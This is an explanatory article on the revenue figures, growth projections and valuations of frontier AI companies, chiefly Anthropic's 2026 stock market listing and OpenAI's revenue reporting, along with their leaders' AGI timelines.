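# Growth projections of frontier AI companies and their leaders' short AI timelines

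## What do frontier AI companies and their leaders forecast?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. Building these models takes so much money up front that the companies depend on investors willing to wait years for results. Their forecasts are of two kinds. Financial projections cover revenue, margins and when a company will bring in more cash than it spends. Timelines are predictions of when AI will match or surpass people at most intellectual work.

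Frontier AI companies make financial projections mainly for investors, and the public mostly learns of them through leaks. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025) reports Anthropic's internal sales goals for 2026, which two anonymous sources gave to Reuters. A company must disclose its finances before it sells shares to the public, and Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. A prospectus mostly covers past results and signed contracts, so would-be buyers turn to bank analysts for forecasts of later years. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on the sale, expects Anthropic's revenue to climb from about $52 billion in 2026 to more than $600 billion in 2030, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026),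 which cites the Financial Times. The bank had earlier projected $322 billion in 2030 for SpaceX's AI division. Google DeepMind gets its money from Alphabet and has no outside investors of its own to persuade.

Timelines reach the public more directly, because the leaders have stated them in interviews and essays for years. Sometimes they discuss timelines and growth together. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive talked about how soon AI would equal a "country of geniuses in a data center" and how fast his company's sales were growing. One number in the interview shows how easily these figures mislead.

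### Run rate and recognised revenue

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had gone from $1 billion to $9-10 billion in 2025. Anthropic's prospectus lists revenue of $4.59 billion for that year, as CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported. Both numbers are right because they measure revenue differently. The prospectus gives recognised revenue, which is the sales that accounting rules assign to a past period, here January to December. Amodei gave the run rate, also called annualised revenue, which scales a recent month's or quarter's sales up to a full year.

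For a company that barely grows, the two hardly differ. If sales grow tenfold in a year at a steady rate, starting from $83 million a month (a run rate of $1 billion), they rise about 21% each month, since twelve increases of 21.15% multiply sales by ten.

For comparison, Anthropic's actual revenue run rate was about $2 billion at the end of March 2025 and $3 billion around the end of May, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI?* (2025). Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* (2025) put it at $4 billion at the start of July, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025) reported that the company had announced $5 billion for August. In October, Anthropic told Reuters that it was approaching $7 billion. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives $9 billion for the end of the year.

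| Month | Steady company: sales in the month ($ million) | Steady company: run rate ($ billion) | Steady company: sales since January ($ billion) | Anthropic's run rate in 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 101 | 1.2 | 0.10 | |
| February | 122 | 1.5 | 0.22 | |
| March | 148 | 1.8 | 0.37 | 2 |
| April | 180 | 2.2 | 0.55 | |
| May | 218 | 2.6 | 0.77 | about 3 |
| June | 264 | 3.2 | 1.03 | 4 |
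| July | 319 | 3.8 | 1.35 | |
| August | 387 | 4.6 | 1.74 | 5 |
| September | 469 | 5.6 | 2.21 | |
| October | 568 | 6.8 | 2.77 | nearly 7 |
| November | 688 | 8.3 | 3.46 | |
| December | 833 | 10.0 | 4.30 | 9 |

By December the steady company can truthfully quote a run rate of $10 billion, although its revenue for the year is $4.3 billion, because it was much smaller for most of the year. Almost half of that revenue came in the last three months. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was also concentrated late in the year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reported that the company recognised $1.16 billion in the first half. The nine-month figure in International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* implies that about $2.1 billion came in the fourth quarter.

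The faster a company grows, the further its recognised revenue for the year falls below its December run rate. If revenue grows tenfold over the year at a steady rate, recognised revenue is 43% of the December run rate. It is 74% if revenue doubles and 96% if revenue grows by 10%. Comparing one company's run rate with another's yearly revenue is therefore partly a comparison of how fast they grow.

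A run rate also depends on the assumption that recent revenue will continue. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds one month's subscription fees times 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Subscribers will probably pay again next month, but customers who pay by usage haven't committed to any future spending. Usage fees made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). National Law Review also notes that Anthropic's financial statements in the prospectus end on September 30, while the run rate it promised to publish beside them is for October 31.

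Revenue does not account for what a company spends. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for these companies is largely the cost of inference, or running a trained model to answer users. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus spending on long-lived assets such as computers and buildings, and negative free cash flow is called cash burn. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated that Anthropic had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, after taking in $3.93 billion from operations and spending $482 million on long-lived assets. For the same six months, the company reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Financial Express attributed nearly all of the net loss to a non-cash accounting charge of $72.4 billion, recorded because the company's valuation had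 risen and increased the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. A headline about Anthropic's "profit" or "loss" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

### Gross and net reporting

In late September 2026, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at almost $70 billion. Nine days after the first reports, the Axios article *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. Mills's sources said the higher figure was an attempt to state OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's accounting method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

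The methods differ on sales through partners, chiefly the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, an AI company that uses gross reporting, as Anthropic does, records $100 of revenue and books the provider's cut as an expense. Under net reporting, which OpenAI uses for certain partner sales, the company records only its own share. US accounting rules allow both methods, and two companies with the same business can reasonably reach different conclusions about which applies. The choice depends on whether the company is the principal in the sale, which controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, or an agent, as the accounting professor Francine McKenna explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

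Reporting revenue gross or net changes a company's margin but not its profit in dollars. Suppose the provider keeps $16 of the $100 a customer pays, and serving the customer costs $40, which leaves $44. If the company reports revenue gross and counts the provider's cut as a direct cost, its margin is 44%. If it reports revenue net, its revenue is $84 and its margin is 52%.

Switching accounting methods would change Anthropic's reported revenue only slightly. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The payments therefore equal about 8% of its revenue, in the middle of the 6-10% range that a person familiar with the company's finances gave Axios. OpenAI keeps far less of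 its partner sales, only 20 cents of each dollar according to people who spoke to Semafor, so gross reporting would raise its revenue substantially.

It is less certain that gross reporting would raise OpenAI's run rate by $20 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead reports that investors applied the 70% revenue growth they had heard about from OpenAI to a $40 billion figure for August. That gives $68 billion, the figure CNBC had reported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). But the 70% was measured from the start of July, as Reuters had written in CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*, so applying it to an August figure counts some of the summer's growth twice. It is more sensible to start from the second quarter, when OpenAI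 recognised $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion at a yearly rate. Growth of 70% brings that to about $46 billion, close to the corrected figure. A person familiar with the numbers had earlier told Semafor that gross reporting would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate, though the company was smaller then.

The uncertainty affects how the two companies rank. Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. If OpenAI's $70 billion was a gross figure, the companies were about level by Anthropic's method. With 8% taken off Anthropic's figure to match OpenAI's method, Anthropic was at roughly $65 billion and OpenAI at roughly $50 billion.

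### Exponential growth

Projections for these companies usually assume that revenue multiplies by the same growth factor, g, each year, whereas an older business might expect to add a fixed amount. Revenue after t years is then R(t) = R(0) × g^t, where R(0) is the starting revenue. Revenue doubles every ln(2) / ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks the industry, fitted an annual growth factor of 3.2 to OpenAI's run rate between the end of 2023 and August 2025, when it reached $13 billion. At that pace, the run rate doubles about every seven months. Four more months of the same growth would bring it to 13 × 3.2^(1/3), or about $19 billion, and OpenAI began 2026 at $20 billion. At Anthropic's tenfold annual growth, revenue doubles every 3.6 months. Goldman's path for Anthropic from 2026 to 2030 requires an annual growth factor of only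 about 1.84, which doubles revenue about every 14 months and still multiplies it more than elevenfold over the four years.

The formula describes growth but is not a reason to expect it to continue. Amodei told Patel that the curve cannot go on forever because the economy is only so large, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Four more years of tenfold growth after 2025 would take Anthropic's revenue from $10 billion to $100 trillion, close to the world's yearly output.

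Small changes in g also change a forecast greatly, and g is hard to estimate from a short record. The analyst Henry Blodget, whose figures appeared in The Irish Times, calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew by 88% in February 2026 and by 4% in September. Over twelve months, the February rate would multiply revenue by almost 2,000 and the September rate by 1.6. In October the run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, which would multiply it by 4.9 over a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter, had the same problem with quarterly figures. It projected about $82 billion for the following year if the third quarter's slowdown continued, but $193 billion or more using any of the growth rates it measured from the prospectus.

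### AGI and powerful AI

Timelines are harder to check than revenue projections because leaders define their target differently. That target is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, requires a system to have all the cognitive abilities that people have. This is a stricter test, since a machine could do most paid work and still lack some of those abilities. Musk has used AI smarter than the smartest human as his threshold.

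Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and carries out tasks that take days or weeks by itself. Millions of copies could run at once, each working faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center".

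A timeline without a definition cannot be scored, because a forecaster can pick the definition after the fact. Amodei's predictions about programming show how much definitions can differ. He had said that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code, and people took him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He described a series of separate milestones to Patel. AI first writes 90% of the lines, then all of them. Next it does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, then all of those. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only later. "AI can do programming" could mean any of these milestones, and years might separate the first from the last. Whether a prediction has come true also depends on where it is measured. Amodei counted the prediction about lines of code as fulfilled "at least at some places", including Anthropic, which is a weaker result than the same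 share across the whole industry.

Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%. Its absence after five years would not contradict that forecast, and he allowed a 10% chance that it would not arrive even within ten. His doubts were about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but he expected AI to handle programming from start to finish in one or two years. AI could therefore meet some parts of his definition long before others, so judging the forecast fairly would require deciding beforehand how many parts have to be met.

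A timeline for capability also doesn't determine when the revenue will arrive. Amodei told Patel that model capabilities are advancing fast, and that diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, is also fast but lags behind. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A lone developer can start using it at once, while a large company adopting the same model has to put it through legal and security review and then set it up for everyone, which can take many months longer.

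## How does an AI company's valuation depend on expected growth?

A share entitles its owner to part of the cash a company produces over its lifetime. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing in November 2026, yet its free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was about $3.45 billion. Investors were paying for cash they expected much later. Analysts estimate the value of that future cash either by forecasting it year by year or by applying a multiple to forecast revenue.

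### Discounted cash flow

To make a discounted cash flow valuation, an analyst forecasts free cash flow (FCF) for each of the next several years, usually five or ten, and reduces each forecast to its value today. Money received later is worth less because it can't be invested in the meantime and because it may never arrive. If the discount rate is r, a cash flow t years away is worth FCF / (1 + r)^t today. At 12%, $100 due in one year is worth $89 now, and $100 due in ten years is worth $32.

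Nobody can forecast every later year separately, so the analyst assumes that free cash flow grows at a modest constant rate, g, forever after the last forecast year. (Here g is a yearly rate such as 3%, not the growth factor in the formula for exponential growth above.) Each later year's discounted cash flow is then (1 + g) / (1 + r) times the one before it, and the whole series adds up to a single figure:

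terminal value = FCF × (1 + g) / (r − g)

FCF is the free cash flow of the last forecast year. The formula only works if g is smaller than r, since otherwise the sum is infinite. With a discount rate (r) of 12% and growth (g) of 3%, the terminal value is about 11.4 times FCF (1.03 / 0.09). This is the value as of the last forecast year, so the analyst has to discount it to the present as well.

The following table values an invented company that burns cash for two years and then grows quickly, using the same 12% and 3%.

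| Year | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Divided by | Value today ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | 1.120 | −17.9 |
| 2 | −10 | 1.254 | −8.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.405 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.574 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.762 | 45.4 |
| All later years (terminal value) | 915.6 | 1.762 | 519.5 |
| Total | | | about 572 |

The first three years together reduce the value, and about 91% of it comes from cash flow after the fifth year. For a company whose cash flow already grows at a steady 3% a year, that share would be 66%.

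This explains why investors put up with heavy losses from a company they expect to grow. If the invented company burned $40 billion in its first year instead of $20 billion, its value would fall by only 3%. If its cash flow in the fifth year were $60 billion instead of $80 billion, its value would fall by 25%, because the terminal value is a multiple of that year's cash flow. A delay reduces the value less than a permanent shortfall does. If the company repeated its first year and everything after it came a year late, its value would fall by about 14%.

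The discount rate also has a large effect, since it applies to every year and appears in the terminal value. Lowering it from 12% to 9.74% raises the invented company's value by 45%, to about $827 billion. Analysts have used both rates for Anthropic.

### Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic

The finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026) published a discounted cash flow valuation in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus. A week earlier, he had argued that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI rather than value them. He meant that investors would judge the shares by what people pay for similar ones, using measures such as the run rate, instead of estimating the cash that each business will produce.

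He put Anthropic's equity at $1.475 trillion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists his assumptions, starting with revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036, which is more than any company earns today. He expected three quarters of it to come from premium models with an operating margin of about 40%, and the rest from cheaper models with a margin of about 10%. That averages 32.5%, and he subtracted five points for the cost of regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Anthropic Really Worth?*. He also assumed that Anthropic must invest $1 for every $3 of added revenue, and used a discount rate of 9.74%. Finally, he lowered the estimate by 5% to account for a 10% chance that Anthropic fails and loses half its value.

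His other scenarios value the equity at anywhere from minus $373 billion to $4.04 trillion. In the best one, revenue reaches $1.5 trillion in 2036 at a 40% margin. In the worst, it reaches $200 billion at a 10% margin. NDTV Profit noted that he counts the present value of Anthropic's compute commitments as debt, so the negative figure means the business would be worth less than it owes. Damodaran concluded that the company would not survive in that scenario, even though its revenue would grow to about four times its 2026 level.

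Many readers objected that the 9.74% discount rate was too low for a company with such large obligations. NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'* reported that their own estimates averaged closer to $1 trillion. Damodaran replied that critics should dispute his assumptions about the business instead of raising the discount rate until they get the value they want. He has a point, since revenue varies by a factor of 7.5 across his scenarios, while the discount rate ranges only from 7.79% to 9.88%. But raising the rate from 9.74% to 12% still lowers the value of the invented company above by 31%, and a similar cut would bring his $1.475 trillion valuation to about $1 trillion, close to his readers' average.

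Aswath Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic depends most on his assumption about target revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View*. If revenue falls short, he expects margins to shrink, Anthropic's contracted compute to sit idle, and the risk of default to rise.

Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejected this kind of valuation altogether, arguing that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics and that nobody can forecast them when a company's main product is so new. He joked that whether analysts get $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion probably depends on whether they assume perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. This exaggerates the effect, since at a 12% discount rate the extra half point raises the terminal value by only about 6%. His broader objection is harder to answer, and the gap between Damodaran's own scenarios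 supports it.

Economics Online's *Real Options Theory* recommends a different method for companies like Anthropic, whose value depends mostly on what they might become. Real options theory treats a chance to expand later much like a financial option, which its holder can use if conditions turn out well and drop if they don't. The approach fits Damodaran's scenarios in one respect, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid. In the worst case, valued at minus $373 billion, their shares would be worth nothing, while in the best case they would be worth the full $4.04 trillion. An analyst would still have to estimate the likelihood of each outcome without help from the option formula.

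### Revenue multiples

As a shortcut, bankers who price a share sale often multiply the company's revenue by a revenue multiple taken from similar companies whose shares already trade. A revenue multiple is a company's value divided by its annual revenue, past or forecast. For the company's value, bankers often use enterprise value, which is the value of the shares plus debt minus cash.

A multiple depends on the same assumptions as a discounted cash flow valuation but leaves them unstated. Suppose a mature company turns 30% of its revenue into free cash flow, which grows at 3% a year, and investors discount it at 12%. The terminal value formula makes the company worth 0.30 × 11.4, or about 3.4 times its revenue. A buyer who pays ten times revenue must therefore expect much higher margins or many years of faster growth.

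Suppose Anthropic has revenue of $195 billion in 2028 and investors then value the company at ten times its revenue. It would be worth $1.95 trillion that year. Discounting that by two years at 12% a year gives 1.95 / 1.12², or about $1.55 trillion today. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Calculation ($ billion) | Value today ($ trillion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
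| $195 billion in 2028, at 10 times revenue | 195 × 10 / 1.12² | 1.55 | |
| The same revenue a year late, in 2029 | 195 × 10 / 1.12³ | 1.39 | −11% |
| A multiple of 7 instead of 10 | 195 × 7 / 1.12² | 1.09 | −30% |
| $120 billion in 2028 | 120 × 10 / 1.12² | 0.96 | −38% |
| $120 billion in 2028 and a multiple of 7 | 120 × 7 / 1.12² | 0.67 | −57% |

Of the single changes, lower revenue reduces the valuation the most, although cutting the multiple to about 6.2 would reduce it equally. Revenue of $120 billion would hardly be a failure, since Anthropic would have to grow by 52% a year to reach it from the roughly $52 billion that Goldman Sachs expects for 2026. Reaching $195 billion would require growth of 94% a year.

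The last row also shows the most realistic kind of disappointment. Investors pay a high multiple because they expect growth to continue, so a company that grows more slowly tends to have both lower revenue and a lower multiple than they expected. For the same reason, the 11% for a delay looks too mild. It is calculated as if investors in 2029 would still pay ten times revenue after waiting an extra year, and it leaves out the cost of compute the company had ordered for customers who came late.

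A valuation of ten times revenue in 2028 would depend on growth after 2028. If Anthropic kept growing until 2032 and then became a mature company worth 3.4 times revenue, it would need nearly $900 billion of revenue in 2032 to give buyers their 12% a year. Revenue would have to grow 46% a year for those four years, or somewhat less if the company produced cash in the meantime. A forecast for 2028 could therefore be exactly right and investors could still lose money if growth after that was too slow.

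### How bankers priced Anthropic

Anthropic was projecting revenue of about $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, two people familiar with its finances told Reuters in August 2026. Bankers and investors were applying multiples to forecasts of this kind. According to the Reuters report, published by CNA as *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, revenue multiples are common for fast-growing software companies that don't yet have settled profits. Looking two years ahead is less usual, but recent precedents include the chipmaker Cerebras, whose backers cited 2028 revenue before its listing, and SpaceX, for which projections went out to 2029.

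The bankers had little use for Anthropic's current earnings because the company was spending so much on compute, training and hiring. Investors were betting that these costs would grow more slowly than revenue. A price based on a multiple of revenue depends on that bet but doesn't specify the profit margin Anthropic has to reach.

ION Analytics calculated that at a valuation of $2 trillion, investors would have been paying ten times projected 2028 revenue. This multiple differs from the one in the illustration above because ION divided the value at listing by revenue two years later, without discounting for the wait. At ten times the projected $195 billion, the company would be worth $1.95 trillion at listing, and a buyer at that price would earn nothing by 2028 unless the shares sold for more than ten times revenue by then.

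The comparison companies were Palantir, which sells data analysis software; Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites; and SpaceX. CNA put Palantir's value at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and Cloudflare's and SpaceX's at 41.6 times theirs. Multiplying $52 billion of revenue for Anthropic by 41.6 gives about $2.2 trillion, close to the figure investors were discussing that summer.

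It is doubtful that these companies are comparable. In *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, the investor Tunguz compared their valuations as multiples of revenue for the next twelve months, at a time when Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion. He estimated Anthropic's multiple at 17, with expected growth of 165%. Palantir's was 49 with growth of 62%, and Cloudflare's was 23 with growth of 29%. The fastest-growing company thus had the lowest multiple. Tunguz attributed this partly to Anthropic's need for capital and its uncertain eventual profits, since it could become either a high-margin software business or something closer to a utility that must keep buying equipment. Cloudflare's multiple also differs greatly between the two sources, at 23 in one and 41.6 in the other. They used different dates and somewhat different definitions of revenue, but a gap this wide makes such multiples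 an unreliable basis for a trillion-dollar price.

In August, several Anthropic backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, according to a Financial Times report cited by Gerut (2026). In October, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event, some investors lowered their estimates from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The Korea Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 tril. IPO valuation* (2026) attributed the lower expectations to Anthropic's infrastructure commitments and to swings in AI-related shares. Institutional investors who advised Anthropic to aim for $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion also mentioned political opposition to data centres and their own heavy exposure to AI, according to Asianet Newsable. These reasons do not include a lower sales forecast for 2028. If the forecast stayed at $195 billion, the fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion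 reduced the valuation from 10.3 to 7.7 times projected sales.

### Working backwards from a price

An analyst can also start from the price and work out what growth would justify it. In June, the data firm PitchBook did this for Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May. That was a post-money valuation, the value implied by the share price in a funding round, including the new money. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) used a 12% discount rate and 3% growth after 2030.

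The calculation is the terminal value formula in reverse. An investor who wants 12% a year needs the $965 billion valuation to reach about $1.52 trillion in four years. Dividing that by 11.4 gives about $133 billion of free cash flow in 2030, near the top of PitchBook's range of $120 billion to $135 billion. PitchBook then assumed that a company with gross margins of 40-50% could turn 30-35% of its revenue into free cash flow, after paying its other costs and taxes. Anthropic would therefore need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. That is seven to nine times the $50 billion run rate it expected for the end of June, and PitchBook knew of no software company that had sustained such growth at this size.

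In its base case, PitchBook expected Anthropic to have the same margins but 2030 revenue of only $250 billion to $350 billion, which made the company worth $550 billion to $875 billion. Its bear case had gross margins staying below 35%, revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion, and a value of $180 billion to $290 billion. Its bull case had margins of 55% or more and a value of $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. The prospectus could show whether margins were on track, but no filing could confirm 2030 revenue four years in advance.

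By the same steps, Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion requires about $206 billion of free cash flow in 2030 and revenue of roughly $590 billion to $690 billion. Goldman's forecast of more than $600 billion falls inside that range, but Goldman was one of the two lead banks selling the shares, so its forecast is weak evidence that the price was right. Still, a buyer who wanted a return of 12% a year and accepted PitchBook's margins had to expect revenue of about that size.

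Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, reached a higher valuation from a lower revenue forecast. Its analysts expected revenue of nearly $360 billion in 2031, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Morningstar's *Anthropic IPO* valued the equity at $1.7 trillion, or $92 a share. On PitchBook's assumptions, that revenue would justify a valuation of only about $820 billion, even at the higher margin. Morningstar must therefore be assuming better margins, a lower discount rate or fast growth well beyond 2031.

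Its scenarios also show how much of a multiple depends on the distant future. In the central case, revenue grows 47% a year for five years and the company is worth about 13 times 2027 sales. In the bull case, revenue grows more than 60% a year and the company is worth $3.4 trillion, or 26 times 2027 sales. Both cases imply about $131 billion of 2027 sales, so the bull case is worth twice as much almost entirely because of what happens after 2027. In the bear case, revenue grows 22% a year and the company is worth about $500 billion, or six times 2027 sales.

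### How projections reach investors

A reader of Anthropic's prospectus would not find the 2028 projection that bankers were using to price the shares. US law discourages companies from publishing such figures when they first sell stock to the public. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the companies label the forecasts as such and attach meaningful warnings, but it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A company may still put projections in its first prospectus, but if it misses them, investors can sue and the company cannot use that defence.

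Investors get the figures in other ways. Companies brief the banks' analysts before a listing, and the $190-200 billion projection leaked ahead of Anthropic's analyst day. Once a company has filed its terms, executives meet large investors on a roadshow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic targets valuation of up to $1.4 trillion for blockbuster IPO* listed events at Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs with Anthropic's chief executive, president and finance chief. The company aimed to sell about 20% of the shares to individuals. Most of them had to rely on press reports for information that larger buyers could ask about in person.

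Anthropic also pitched investors a total addressable market of about $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the US economy. As Fortune (2026) explained, such a figure is the revenue a company could theoretically earn if it captured its whole market, so it is not a forecast. Damodaran thought the market for AI products and services might eventually be worth $5 trillion or more. His $1 trillion forecast for Anthropic would be a fifth of that market but only about 3% of the $30 trillion one, so it looks modest next to the larger figure.

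### The listing and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic's valuation grew about as fast as its sales until early 2026 and more slowly after that. The private valuations in the table come from The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026). The last column divides each valuation by the closest available run rate.

| Date | Valuation ($ billion) | Run rate ($ billion) | Multiple of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
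| March 2025 | 61.5 | 2 | 31 |
| September 2025 | 183 | 5 | 37 |
| February 2026 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| May 2026 | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| November 2026 (listing) | about 1,500 | 81 | 19 |

Investors paid less for each dollar of current sales at the listing than they had twenty months earlier. The valuation rose 24-fold entirely because the run rate grew about 40-fold. The formulas predict a lower multiple of sales when a company has less of its fast growth ahead of it. Still, 19 times sales is a high price for a company without steady profits.

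Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, which valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion. An analyst quoted in The Korea Times thought Anthropic had deliberately aimed below market expectations so that investors could bid the price up. Investors bid it up to a final price of $83, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading.

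Damodaran had by then lowered his estimate of Anthropic's value to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, because he expected higher compute costs and more regulation. Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share* reported that he was alarmed that his estimate was so close to a banker's price and said he would rather buy well below it.

The price soon moved far from both figures. It dropped to $73.85 on November 25 and reached a record $122.18 on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. It is hard to think of any news about revenue in 2030 that would explain a 65% rise in eight days. CNA put the company's market value on December 3 at about $1.63 trillion, which appears to count only outstanding shares. The $1.5 trillion at listing also included employees' stock options and restricted shares. With those included, the December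 3 price values Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion, more than its backers had hoped for in August.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus the same month but is still private. In November it was seeking $30 billion in what investors expected to be its last private round before a possible listing in early 2027, according to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* put the valuation in that round at $1.25 trillion, up from about $852 billion in the spring. At that price, OpenAI would be worth 25 times its annualized revenue of about $50 billion. Anthropic's multiple at listing was 19, or about 20 using OpenAI's accounting method, so OpenAI is asking investors to pay more per dollar of revenue than Anthropic did.

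## How much revenue did the companies project, and how much did they earn?

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 were relying on forecasts for 2028 or 2030, which nobody can check yet. But Anthropic and OpenAI made earlier projections for 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about twice what it had projected that February, and its 2026 revenue will be more than three times what it projected in November 2025. OpenAI has come much closer to its yearly projections and will probably beat the one for 2026, although it has repeatedly missed shorter-term targets.

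### What the companies have earned

Anthropic's recognised revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that the 2025 figure was 1,089% higher than the year before, which implies revenue of about $386 million in 2024. Revenue grew by a factor of 9.4 in 2024 and 11.9 in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it reached $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025.

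These figures are close to the revenue implied by the run rates that Anthropic had announced. If a run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from a to b over a year, the revenue for that year is (b − a) / ln(b / a). Clubic's *Ça nous a surpris* gives Anthropic's run rate as $10 million in 2022, $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion at the end of 2024. The formula then gives revenue of $39 million in 2023 and $391 million in 2024, both within 5% of the recognised figures. This is reassuring because outsiders had little else to go on before the prospectus.

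The quarterly figures show more clearly how growth has changed. Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), and from subtracting one period's total from another's.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue ($ billion) | Growth on the previous quarter | Growth factor over a year at that pace | OpenAI's revenue ($ billion) | Growth on the previous quarter |
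|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | | | about 3.5 | |
| Q4 2025 | 2.05 | 48% | 4.8 | about 5.2 | |
| Q1 2026 | 4.74 | 132% | 29 | about 5.7 | |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 35 | 6.7 | 18% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 4.6 | 10 | about 50% |

Early press reports put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, a rate that would multiply revenue by about 4.4 over a year. The amended prospectus raised both numbers slightly. By either set of figures, growth returned to roughly its late-2025 pace after two much faster quarters. Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter.

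Anthropic's run rate rose only from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models. Customers had disliked several of its releases, while OpenAI's new model Astra impressed them. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and in October it did, with the run rate reaching $81 billion.

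Much of Anthropic's growth has come from customers it already had. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900. Total revenue over the previous twelve months was about 13 times the year-earlier figure. If both measures cover the same customers and periods, around $9 of every $13 came from existing customers and $4 from new ones. A small part of the revenue is unlikely to last. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic estimates 5-7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. The company expects that share to fall as it enforces the rules better.

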